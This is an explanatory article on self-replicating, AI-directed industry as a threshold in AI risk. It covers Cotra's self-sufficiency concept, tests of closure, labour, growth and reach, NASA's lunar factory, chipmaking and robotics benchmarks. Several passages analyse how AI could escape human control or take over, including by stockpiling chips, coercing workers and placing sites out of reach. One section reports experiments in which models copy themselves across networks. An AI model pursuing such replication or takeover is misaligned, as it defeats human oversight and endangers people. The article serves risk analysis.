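# Self-replicating industry and expansion beyond Earth as a threshold in AI risk

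## Defining the threshold

Self-replicating industry is a set of machines that together can make more of the same set, though no single machine has to copy itself. A mine, a smelter, a chip plant, a power station and a robot workshop would qualify if together they could produce another of each. The human economy already reproduces itself this way, but people do some of the work at almost every step.

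The subject bears on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems depend on human workers. Advanced models run on specialised chips in data centres, and AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, has traced what this hardware depends on. People run the power plants that supply its electricity, and other people make replacements for parts of the grid that break. The chips last about five to seven years, and only a few firms, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step of making new ones. Much of these firms' knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and practice, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

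This dependence on people limits what a hostile or runaway AI system could do. Operators can cut the system's power, and suppliers can stop delivering chips and spare parts. Even a system that nobody managed to switch off would fail in time if the people who maintain the power grid stopped working, because machines cannot yet do their jobs.

The threshold is the point at which AI-directed industry can sustain and enlarge itself without people, and has sites so numerous or so well protected that people cannot practically stop it. Industry beyond Earth is relevant because satellites and lunar factories would be harder to reach than buildings on the ground, and because space offers energy and raw material for further growth.

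### Self-sufficient AI

The industrial half of that definition draws most on the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need: the chips they run on, the industries that produce and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. The population is self-sufficient if the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until they reach hard physical limits, and she expects that growth on this scale would involve colonising space.

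Her essay, first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what this would take. Just to stay switched on, the systems would have to operate many robots that repair power lines and buildings and eventually replace them. To make more copies of themselves, the systems could at first shrink their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but only up to a point. After that, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. If growth continued over several orders of magnitude, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and deal with the heat and pollution from their factories. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what people know now.

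The definition covers deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI system could in principle run every power plant, but people still build and maintain the plants because the work hasn't been handed over. If those people died, the system might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid. Cotra considers including deployment an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, so anyone who expects a long gap between ability and deployment disagrees with her on an important point.

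Cotra proposed the term because "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had become too loose to forecast. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball was arguing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model already on sale, more or less met that standard. Cotra disagreed, though she did not find the dispute very interesting. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they used a weaker definition of AGI, under which it had nearly arrived already.

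Self-sufficiency is harder to define loosely than AGI. Few people who believe that AGI is here also believe that the data centres would keep running and multiplying after a plague that killed everyone. The milestone is also directly linked to human extinction, the worst outcome that AI safety researchers discuss, because a system that wiped out humanity before it could support itself would stop running too.

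It is difficult to decide which industries the threshold should include. Clara Collier, who chaired a discussion between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, pointed out that the chips and power that directly support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A chip plant needs chemicals, the chemical works needs pumps, and making the pumps requires ore that somebody has to mine and transport. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take over many such jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write both code and essays from one broad body of training data. This forecast about robotics does not settle which industries AI would have to run to be self-sufficient, and any claim that it has become so depends on a list of them.

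### How many people, and how skilled

Full self-sufficiency would come late, and Cotra thinks weaker versions of it will matter more to policymakers. In the same discussion, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee considered how many people a given population of AI systems needs and how much those people have to know. Specialists with decades of experience have considerable power over whoever runs a chip plant that relies on them. If the AI system has all the expertise, it can direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, and almost anyone can replace a worker who refuses.

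Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, establish what humans and robots each do at every step, and track the number of people needed as it falls. That number matters for takeover risk because nobody could secretly coerce or recruit millions of workers across many countries. If only hundreds or thousands were needed, a small group of willing defectors, or of people acting under threat, might be enough.

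Lee accepts that an AI-run society of human workers with earpieces could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would need far more than a few thousand people. He argues that much physical work is scattered, such as climbing telephone poles, moving through crawl spaces to connect cables, and standing ready at a particular mine in Chile for the 1% of the job that the machine cannot do. That 1% adds up across every product that a modern economy uses. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

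His objection is strong against any plan to automate the present economy. It is weaker against an industry designed from the start to use few materials and few sites, which would not need the mine in Chile if it could use a poorer ore nearby. Nobody has yet shown that such an industry could make advanced chips.

Later in 2026 Cotra set out a longer scale in another Planned Obsolescence essay, based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people were removed. In farming, as in every other major sector so far, output would fall by 100%, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. In Cotra's terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner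 adds expense to a strong chess program without improving its play.

Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip plants, equipment makers and power stations. She thought research adequacy was very close and might already have been passed. Production supremacy, the far end of the scale, would mean that people contribute nothing to mining, building or any other physical task with a measurable result. She places it well beyond bare self-sufficiency and thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world at that point if they wanted to, because every country would rely on a fully automated military.

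### Four tests

An industry has crossed the threshold when it passes four tests at once: closure, labour without people, growth and reach.

Closure is the share of an industry's parts, materials and energy that it can make for itself, usually counted by mass. Engineers who study self-replicating systems use the word "vitamins" for the parts that such a system has to import, typically items like chips and precision bearings. Counting by mass can overstate an industry's self-sufficiency, because its vitamins may weigh almost nothing, yet production stops when they run out. An industry with 99% closure and no chip plant can operate only as long as its stock of chips lasts.

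Labour without people is separate from closure. A remote mining colony that made everything it used would have complete closure even if it employed ten thousand miners, while a factory with no staff might buy in every component. To pass the labour test, machines have to do all the work, including repairs and dealing with unforeseen faults, so that no people are needed. In practice, the danger Cotra describes, of a few people working under coercion, begins somewhat before that point.

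Growth means that the industry produces new equipment faster than the old equipment wears out. This is a stricter condition than Cotra's adequacy, which only requires some output. Let K be the number of working chips, P the number made each year and L the lifetime of a chip in years. If the chips are of evenly mixed ages, K/L of them fail each year, so the stock grows only when

P/K > 1/L.

If chips last five to seven years, the range AI Impacts gives for L, an industry has to replace roughly 14% to 20% of them every year to keep the number constant. An unstaffed chip plant that replaced 5% a year would be a remarkable achievement, but the AI population that relied on it would still shrink. The same inequality applies to robots, transformers and lithography machines, each with its own lifetime, and whichever item is replaced most slowly relative to its losses limits the rest. Above the break-even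 point, growth is usually measured by doubling time, which is how long an industry needs to make as much productive equipment as it already has.

Reach is people's ability to switch off, cut off, seize or destroy a facility with consequences they would accept. An industry passes this test only when people have lost that ability. Even if a government is able to bomb a data centre, it may refuse to because its hospitals and banks run on the computers inside. Distance can put an industry beyond reach, as can hardening its sites to survive attack or the loss of outside supplies. So can redundancy, which means having enough separate sites that the industry survives losing some of them. Redundancy must cover every essential product, so a hundred data centres that all depend on one lithography factory count as a single site.

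Reach is the main addition to Cotra's concept. A self-sufficient industry might occupy a single valley, where a government that noticed it in time could quickly destroy it. Conversely, a bunker or satellite full of chips may be very hard to attack, but if it makes no replacements, it will stop working when the chips wear out.

### Copying software and copying industry

AI safety researchers have for some years studied a different kind of self-replication, in which an AI model copies its own software to another computer and runs there without permission. A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Copying the file takes few resources, and evaluators can test whether a model could manage all the other steps by itself.

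The UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of such tests in 2025, called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that hardware and staying there. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did well at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new hardware and keeping their access. The Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions at that time, and it had no evidence of a model trying spontaneously.

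In May 2026, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported experiments in which models went further and carried out the whole sequence. Over about a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, reported tests of models that anyone can download. The strongest, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four out of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller models could complete many of the steps but not string them together. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that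 copies might then spread across household devices with a doubling time of days.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the experimenters had told the programs to spread, launched them with their own testing software and left the target machines without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. These are fair criticisms of any claim that such a worm is about to appear, but they do not change the narrower finding that a freely available model can now put the steps together.

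Reviewers of the wider evidence have been cautious. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting findings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities robustly over long periods in the real world, which no system could do when the report came out in February. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025, and the experiments of May and October have since produced complete replication, though only in artificial settings.

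None of these experiments involved making a chip, a cable or a power station. A model that copies itself a million times takes over hardware that people have already built, and its spread stops when it runs out of suitable machines. Growth with a doubling time of days therefore differs from industrial growth, which would add machines. The copies also still depend on the human economy for electricity and network repairs, and when a device breaks, the copy on it is lost.

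Software replication is relevant to the fourth test because copies on many devices have no central off switch, so people would have trouble finding and removing them all. A system that had spread this way might also earn money, buy computing power and hire people, which could be first steps towards a physical base. But it would completely fail the tests of closure, labour and growth.

### Whether it deserves separate treatment

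The argument for singling out the threshold starts from the AI system's own survival. AI Impacts argued that killing every human from something like today's position would be suicide for the system responsible, because it would also destroy the power grid and the chip supply. A system might learn to do everything itself beforehand, but it would need to practise, since staking its future on untested skill at chipmaking would be reckless, and practice on that scale is visible. Humans should find it much easier to tell whether an advanced system is operating its own chip plant than whether it is deceiving them about its aims, which may be very hard to detect. A columnist in Asia Times similarly argued that an AI in control of everything from mining to robot manufacture could safely dispense with humanity, but that it will need human agents in the physical world for years to come.

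A reader of the AI Impacts essay replied that it overstated the obstacles because it didn't consider how a system determined to overcome them would approach them. The objection has some merit, since a system that planned ahead could stockpile chips and spare parts, or keep some skilled people alive. It would then need to master fewer things before acting, though it would still have to master the others eventually.

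Research led by Michael Vermeer at RAND, an American policy institute, also supports the argument. He described it in a 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. Even launching all of the more than 12,000 nuclear weapons in existence would fall short of extinction. A combination of designed pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves. Industrial production of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people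 to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would have to operate without human support because some people would survive the collapse of society and would still have to be killed.

Vermeer's requirement is weaker than Cotra's. To outlast scattered survivors, a system has to keep running only as long as they do, perhaps for a few years on stored parts and a protected power supply, so it does not need to make chips indefinitely. The lack of self-sufficient industry is therefore a much weaker restraint on a system that is indifferent to its own survival than on one that aims to keep existing. AI Impacts acknowledges this limit, since its argument assumes long-term goals, and notes that people have committed murder-suicide.

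The main argument against a separate threshold is that people could lose control well before it is reached. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and hold it, while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Human rulers have long lived off the labour of people they controlled. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she suggested that AI systems better than the best human experts at any remote computer work could use human workers to build robots for them, whether or not they had already taken over. AI Impacts replies that such a system would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which would be harder to get than the cooperation of a chosen few. This reply becomes weaker as the number of essential workers falls.

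For this reason the threshold is a poor guide to when precautions should begin, and Cotra says nobody should wait for it before putting safety measures in place. The threshold marks a change in what people could do after a failure. Workers whom an AI system needs can strike, sabotage the machinery or do the job badly, so a takeover that depends on them may still fail. Once the industry can run without them and they can no longer reach it, they lose these ways of resisting.

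It would also be hard to tell when the threshold had been crossed. Cotra expects a period in which robots are common and AI does most of the research, while a few people still do odd jobs and nobody can say how replaceable they are. The only conclusive test would be to remove all the people and see whether the machines could carry on, which no company or government would do. Similarly, she thinks machines will probably reach adequacy, the point at which they can just manage to run a sector alone, some time before anyone bothers to let them try. An observer therefore has to rely on indirect measures, such as how many workers each stage of production still employs, which parts the industry still has to buy from outside, and how many sites could make each of those parts.

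## Measuring how much of itself an industry can make

Researchers studied closure, the first of the four tests, long before anyone applied it to AI. Around 1950 they asked whether a machine could, in principle, make another machine as complicated as itself. Engineers later asked how much of itself a factory could make, and what people would still have to send it.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

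One old argument held that machines could never reproduce. To copy itself, a machine would need a description of itself. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper of 1951, outlined a machine that avoids this regress. An interview published by Web of Stories goes through its components. A constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier duplicates the instructions, and a controller switches between the two. The fourth component is the instructions themselves, which the machine stores on a tape. It reproduces in three steps:

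1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which follows it and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it without acting on it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the new machine on.

The regress disappears because the machine both follows the tape as instructions and copies it. The copier can duplicate any tape without interpreting it, so the tape has to describe only the other three components, not itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same two ways.

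Von Neumann pictured the physical version of this machine in a "sea" of loose parts. It would pick up a part, check whether the part was listed on its tape, throw it back if not, and carry on until it could join the right parts together. He never worked this version out rigorously. His formal proof uses a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern in this grid could be both a general-purpose computer and a general-purpose constructor, and could therefore build a copy of itself.

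The proof removes the logical objection but not the practical one, because the machine in the sea is supplied with ready-made parts. Von Neumann saw that sufficiently complex parts could make the problem trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Any claim of self-replication therefore depends on what people supplied at the start.

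### NASA's lunar factory

Freitas and Gilbreath edited the report of a study that NASA held in the summer of 1980. One team designed a factory meant to use lunar soil instead of ready-made parts. The factory would grow from a 100-tonne seed and make 100 tonnes of its own components each year.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the design's eight subsystems. Mining robots dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which uses acid to extract metals and other elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, and an assembly section joins the parts into machines. Paving robots melt soil into basalt slabs to make a floor for the factory to spread over. Radio beacons help the robots find their position, a central computer runs the operation, and a roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

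Freitas and Zachary chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. They also found that some equipment could not be made much smaller. The acid plant, for example, had a minimum practical size of about one tonne, and the design needed two. They called their figures crude estimates and offered them as a proof of principle.

The study gives a closure of 90 to 96%, but this figure comes from earlier analyses of non-replicating space factories. The remaining 4 to 10% would be imported from Earth. The team thought complete closure was achievable in principle, although importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

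### Counting by mass, by parts and by knowledge

The team had its own way of calculating closure by mass, which started from the soil. For a given element, let O be its share of the finished machinery, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The factory then has to process

R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. The team set E at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If copper accounted for just 1% of the machinery, the factory would have to process about 750 kg.

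When a plant extracts the elements one after another from the same soil, the scarcest element sets the total. Freitas and Zachary compared three assumptions about what the factory would consist of:

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machinery for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials used in the United States, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
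| Materials used by US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases the factory passes 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil, and most of the digging is for the last few per cent. Designing the factory to use fewer, more common elements helps a great deal.

The same arithmetic shows how a high score by mass can mislead. In the example above, a factory that stopped at 14 kg of soil would get about 2% of the copper and have almost no copper wire, yet its closure would fall by only one percentage point, to 99%. The NASA team avoided this problem by cutting its wire from aluminium. Chips are a harder case. They consist mostly of silicon, which makes up a fifth of the soil, so they appear almost fully covered when only materials are counted. But making a working chip takes far more than having the right atoms.

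Counting parts is more realistic but takes far more work. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team thought that four processes could probably make most of them: plaster casting, laser machining, extrusion and the deposition of thin metal films. To prove this, it would have had to list every screw, spring and gasket and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The team expected such a list to take tens of thousands of working hours, so it argued only that the claim was plausible. The appendix also doesn't cover how to make electronics, for which the team allowed 7 tonnes of equipment.

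Closing one gap can open others, because any machine that engineers add to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, r new parts that were not on the list before. A list that starts with N parts then grows to

N × (1 + r + r² + …) = N / (1 − r),

provided that r is less than 1. If r is 0.5 the list doubles, and if r is 0.99 it grows a hundredfold. If r is 1 or more, it never ends. The human economy shows that a finite list exists, since people and machines together already make every kind of machine in use. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small such an economy could be.

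Knowledge is the hardest of the three to count. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed's computers would need about 16 billion bits to run the factory and 272 billion to describe it, or roughly 2 and 34 gigabytes. An ordinary phone can now store that much. But a factory has closure of information only if it can direct all its own work, including unforeseen repairs. A factory that stores many manuals but has to consult engineers on Earth whenever a furnace malfunctions still lacks closure.

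### What 96% closure would cost

Suppose the 100-tonne seed can make 96% of its own mass. After ten doublings it has grown to 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 tonnes. Of the 102,300 tonnes added, 4%, or 4,092 tonnes, came from outside. These imports weigh about 41 times as much as the original seed, and most are the items hardest to make. The first doubling needs 4 tonnes of imports and the tenth needs 2,048. Replacing worn-out equipment would require more imports.

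Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) found the same problem when they modelled a lunar industry in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They concluded that within a few decades even its tiny computer chips would cost too much to launch, so the industry would need its own lithography machines.

A stockpile of vitamins delays the problem less than one might expect. If an industry cuts its imported share from 4% to 2%, the same stockpile lets it double about once more, and cutting the share from 4% to 1% lets it double twice more. These gains are small for the effort required, and only complete closure removes the limit.

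Exponential growth turns a slight dependence on outside supplies into a heavy one, which mostly makes such an industry easier to stop. This helps less if the missing items weigh very little. If the industry lacked only chips, and chips made up one part in 100,000 of its mass, ten doublings would require about one tonne of them, which a single lorry could deliver. Because people could easily miss such shipments, they would have to rely on controlling the few plants that make chips.

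### What people have built

No existing machine comes close to the NASA design. By the end of the 1950s, researchers had built simple devices that could replicate in highly specialised surroundings, but these started from manufactured parts and did nothing useful besides replicate.

The best-known later attempt is RepRap, a project that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began in 2005 to develop 3D printers that could print parts for more printers. A RepRap machine makes many of its own plastic components, but people supply the plastic, the metal rods, and the motors and electronics that drive and control the machine. They also assemble each new printer by hand.

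Modular robots have the opposite limitation. Also in 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University showed that a small stack of motorised cubes, called Molecubes, could assemble a second stack. The robot did all the assembly but made none of the parts. People placed the cubes within its reach, with a motor and electronics already inside each one.

Lipson, now at Columbia University, also co-wrote *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which describes robots built from bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. Each module weighs 280 grams and carries its own batteries. Six modules formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh module and used it as a walking stick, which raised its speed down a slope by about two-thirds.

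Wyder and colleagues use the word "metabolism" only for growth in which robots get no outside help except energy and material, which may be finished robot parts. Their robots made none of their own components. A person also steered them from a keyboard, and the group had to build a ledge and an obstacle in the right places for the folding to work. The experiment is good evidence that robots can reuse and replace modules, but it has little bearing on closure because it started from parts about as elaborate as the ones in von Neumann's sea.

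Ellery (2022) is more optimistic in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. Ellery reports having 3D-printed electric motors, which would fill one of RepRap's largest gaps, and thinks that suitable raw materials exist in every star system. Ellery also proposes printing neural-network circuits from a similar range of materials, but had not yet built a working device. More recent designs still import their processors. Yordanov and Sotirov's model of a lunar factory, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, keeps them in one protected hub with the precision measuring equipment.

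### The Autofac proposal

A machine that both made parts and assembled them would combine the strengths of RepRap and the modular robots. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), proposes one called the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across and weighing 50 kg. It would contain a small two-armed robot, a milling machine, a lathe and about ten other tools at one-fifth of normal size. An AI model in a distant data centre would direct the robot, with help from people when the model got stuck. The Autofac would build a copy of itself in about five weeks from a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

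By weight, an Autofac's inputs would be 92% steel and 6% lubricant and cutting fluid. The remaining 2% includes copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman wants the machines to build their own windmills and steel mill, after which people would send only a one-kilogram "starter pack" for each new Autofac. He imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. They would need about a million tonnes of starter packs.

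Readers of the proposal first objected to measuring by weight. One suggested measuring effort instead, by sale value or number of people employed, since steel is cheap because it is easy to work. Feynman agreed that the vitamins were worth far more per kilogram. Another reader noticed that Feynman had taken his proportions from the US economy, which relies on electronics from China and Taiwan.

Machine shops now cut steel with carbide tools, which an Autofac could not make, so Feynman would go back to hardened steel tools, which the machine could soften, reshape and harden again. He thought that about six alloys and four sizes of screw would be enough. Critics also objected that good tool steel contains uncommon metals, that motor cores need thin insulated sheets of special steel, and that large specialised plants waste much less energy and material. Feynman would accept some waste in return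 for faster copying. His answer is reasonable for metal parts, which workshops made in roughly this way a century ago, but there is no equally simple older method for making chips.

The most informative criticism came from someone who had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still replaced worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, spent up to an hour getting the dimensions right again, and cleared away tangled metal shavings. A later comment in the same exchange estimated that automating the production of almost any metal part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 person-years. Complete closure would take much more, because each vitamin the system imports requires a process it does not yet contain, such as making circuit boards, plastics or furnace linings.

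Feynman answered that the Autofacs would share what they learned, so people would have to solve each problem only once. He called this "a hope and only a hope". The total amount of human help will keep rising unless requests for help per machine fall by at least half each time the number of machines doubles.

Jackson Wagner, another commenter, argued that AI capable of replacing engineers as well as machinists would remove the need for such a simple design. Such an AI could manage a large and varied industry, which would be more efficient and could make more of its own vitamins. If Wagner is right, closure is more likely to come from ordinary industry as AI replaces its workers, and watching for a small universal machine would be a mistake.

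One reader thought that an Autofac with imported electronics had been technically possible for decades, at least under remote control, and that nobody had built one because it would be unprofitable. If so, closure above 90% by mass was achievable long before advanced AI, and a company announcing such a figure tomorrow would be very weak evidence of how near the threshold is.

### Chips, the hardest case

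Several readers of the Autofac proposal expected it to import its chips. One pointed out that even 1980s-quality chips require a couple of dozen exotic and extremely pure ingredients, so the machines would have to build a complex chemical industry first.

Chipmaking begins with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves silicon that is about 98 or 99% pure. Chemical plants convert this silicon into a liquid compound, distil it, and turn it back into solid silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another factory melts the purified silicon in a crucible, which must itself be very pure quartz, and slowly draws out a single large crystal. Saws cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers, and other machines polish them.

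At the chip plant, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add new material. The plant repeats this cycle dozens of times to build transistors and wiring, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which the lithography machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet machines. Each weighs more than the entire 100-tonne NASA seed, and the team had allowed 7 tonnes of that seed for all chipmaking.

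The comparison is a little unfair, because NASA's factory needed only the chips of its time. Older kinds of chip can be made with much lighter equipment, and they are good enough to control motors and furnaces. But an AI-directed industry would also have to run the AI, and older chips could run far less of it than the same weight of modern ones.

Using the equipment also takes skill, and Cotra and Lee discussed whether AI could acquire it. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down.

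Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI systems on this unwritten knowledge by then, because automating a Taiwanese specialist's work is profitable. She added that AI systems may become so good at learning in general that they won't need the specialist. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through efficient experiments.

Human attempts to copy the leading chipmakers support Lee's view, and Clara Collier mentioned in the same discussion that efforts to bring chip production back to the United States keep running into a shortage of people with the right training. But this evidence is about people learning from other people, so it doesn't show that an AI system would learn as slowly if it could observe every machine in a working plant for years.

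Cotra's first reply depends on companies wanting to do this. Lee was doubtful because he assumed that plants had already automated most routine tasks and that automating further would save little more than wages. Cotra and Collier answered that the main benefit would be expansion, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the largest manufacturer, can produce. The demand for chips supports their view that companies have a motive, but the machining company's experience suggests that automation could still be slow. That company had good commercial reasons to automate fully and still needed people after ten years. The best evidence for Cotra's first reply would be a chip plant that maintained its output as its specialists left and AI systems handled more of its faults.

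Her second reply needs different evidence, namely an AI system that gets an unfamiliar production process working from documents and experiments alone. Progress in general reasoning makes this more likely, but a test that requires a finished advanced chip still takes about three months, however clever the experimenter is. Simulations and tests on partly finished wafers would shorten the delay.

The two replies also lead to different kinds of industry. An AI system that had learned from today's specialists could run today's plants, which would still depend on all their suppliers. A simpler industry, with fewer sites and materials, would need processes that nobody has operated, so the AI would have no specialists to learn from. Only Cotra's second reply applies to that case. If chip plants in Taiwan lose most of their staff over the next few years, this will be strong evidence of progress on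 labour, but the plants will be no closer to making their own lithography machines.

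## Judging whether robots can replace human labour

An industry that made all its own parts would still fail the second test, labour without people, if it relied on technicians to keep it running. Factory robots already weld, paint and lift without help, but only because people arrange the work to suit them. Workers put each part in the right place, facing the right way, and repair the robots when they stop.

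### What the work demands

A self-maintaining industry would have no human helpers. Its robots would have to pick up unfamiliar objects, some of them bent, greasy or tangled. They would also have to repair other machines, which is often harder than building them, because breakdowns vary and the repairer may have to work by feel behind a panel. Some would have to work in mines or crawl spaces that nobody has laid out for machines.

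The robots would also have to last long enough to repay their own making. Suppose that making one robot, from ore to final test, takes B hours of robot work, that a robot works for H hours before it wears out, and that robots spend a share m of their time repairing one another. They can replace themselves only if

H × (1 − m) > B.

If B were 2,000 hours and repairs took a fifth of all working time, each robot would have to work 2,500 hours to keep the number of robots constant. Any work on chips or power stations would add to that total.

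### Two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in her Planned Obsolescence essay that it might arrive within five. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical production at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities exist.

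Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before his discussion with Cotra, he visited a university campus where Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but most places still have no such robots. Lee knows of no missing invention that would explain this, and suspects a mixture of repairs, the human labour still needed and thin profits. Clara Collier replied that automating a chip plant would be far more profitable than automating lunch delivery.

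Cotra's forecast rests on more than humanoid robots. She thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it could take decades. Slow progress in robotics would therefore lower Cotra's estimate but not refute it.

### Brains or bodies

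Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that they are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them, while Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially their hands.

One way to separate the limits of a robot's control software from those of its body is to have people steer it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 tasks for two-armed robots, such as plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The best of ten AI control models completed 12.8% of its trials. Human experts, who controlled the same robots by moving a matching pair of arms, completed all of theirs, so the whole difference on these tasks came from the control software. But the experts had helped record the demonstrations used to train the models, so people already knew the arms could do these tasks.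 The experiment can't show how much other work would need better hands.

Four months later, a general AI model had closed much of this gap on simpler tasks. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 control an ordinary robot arm with three cameras and a two-fingered gripper. They gave the model no training on the tasks and no ready-made grasping routines. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two models built specifically to control robots succeeded in 49 and 30. In one trial, the model had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. The model slid the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

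The same group also compared AI models using the same robot and software. Across 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which was on sale at the start of 2026, succeeded 35% of the time, while Opus 5.5 succeeded 83% of the time. This is the best evidence so far for Cotra's view, since changing only the AI model more than doubled the success rate.

The group also let Opus 5.5 practise by attempting each of *RoboDojo*'s 42 simulated tasks up to 48 times and keeping notes and code for later attempts. This raised its success rate on new layouts from 26% to 84%, compared with 76% for Chen and colleagues' human experts. The 84% somewhat overstates typical performance, because the group ran the practice five times for each task and tested the most successful run.

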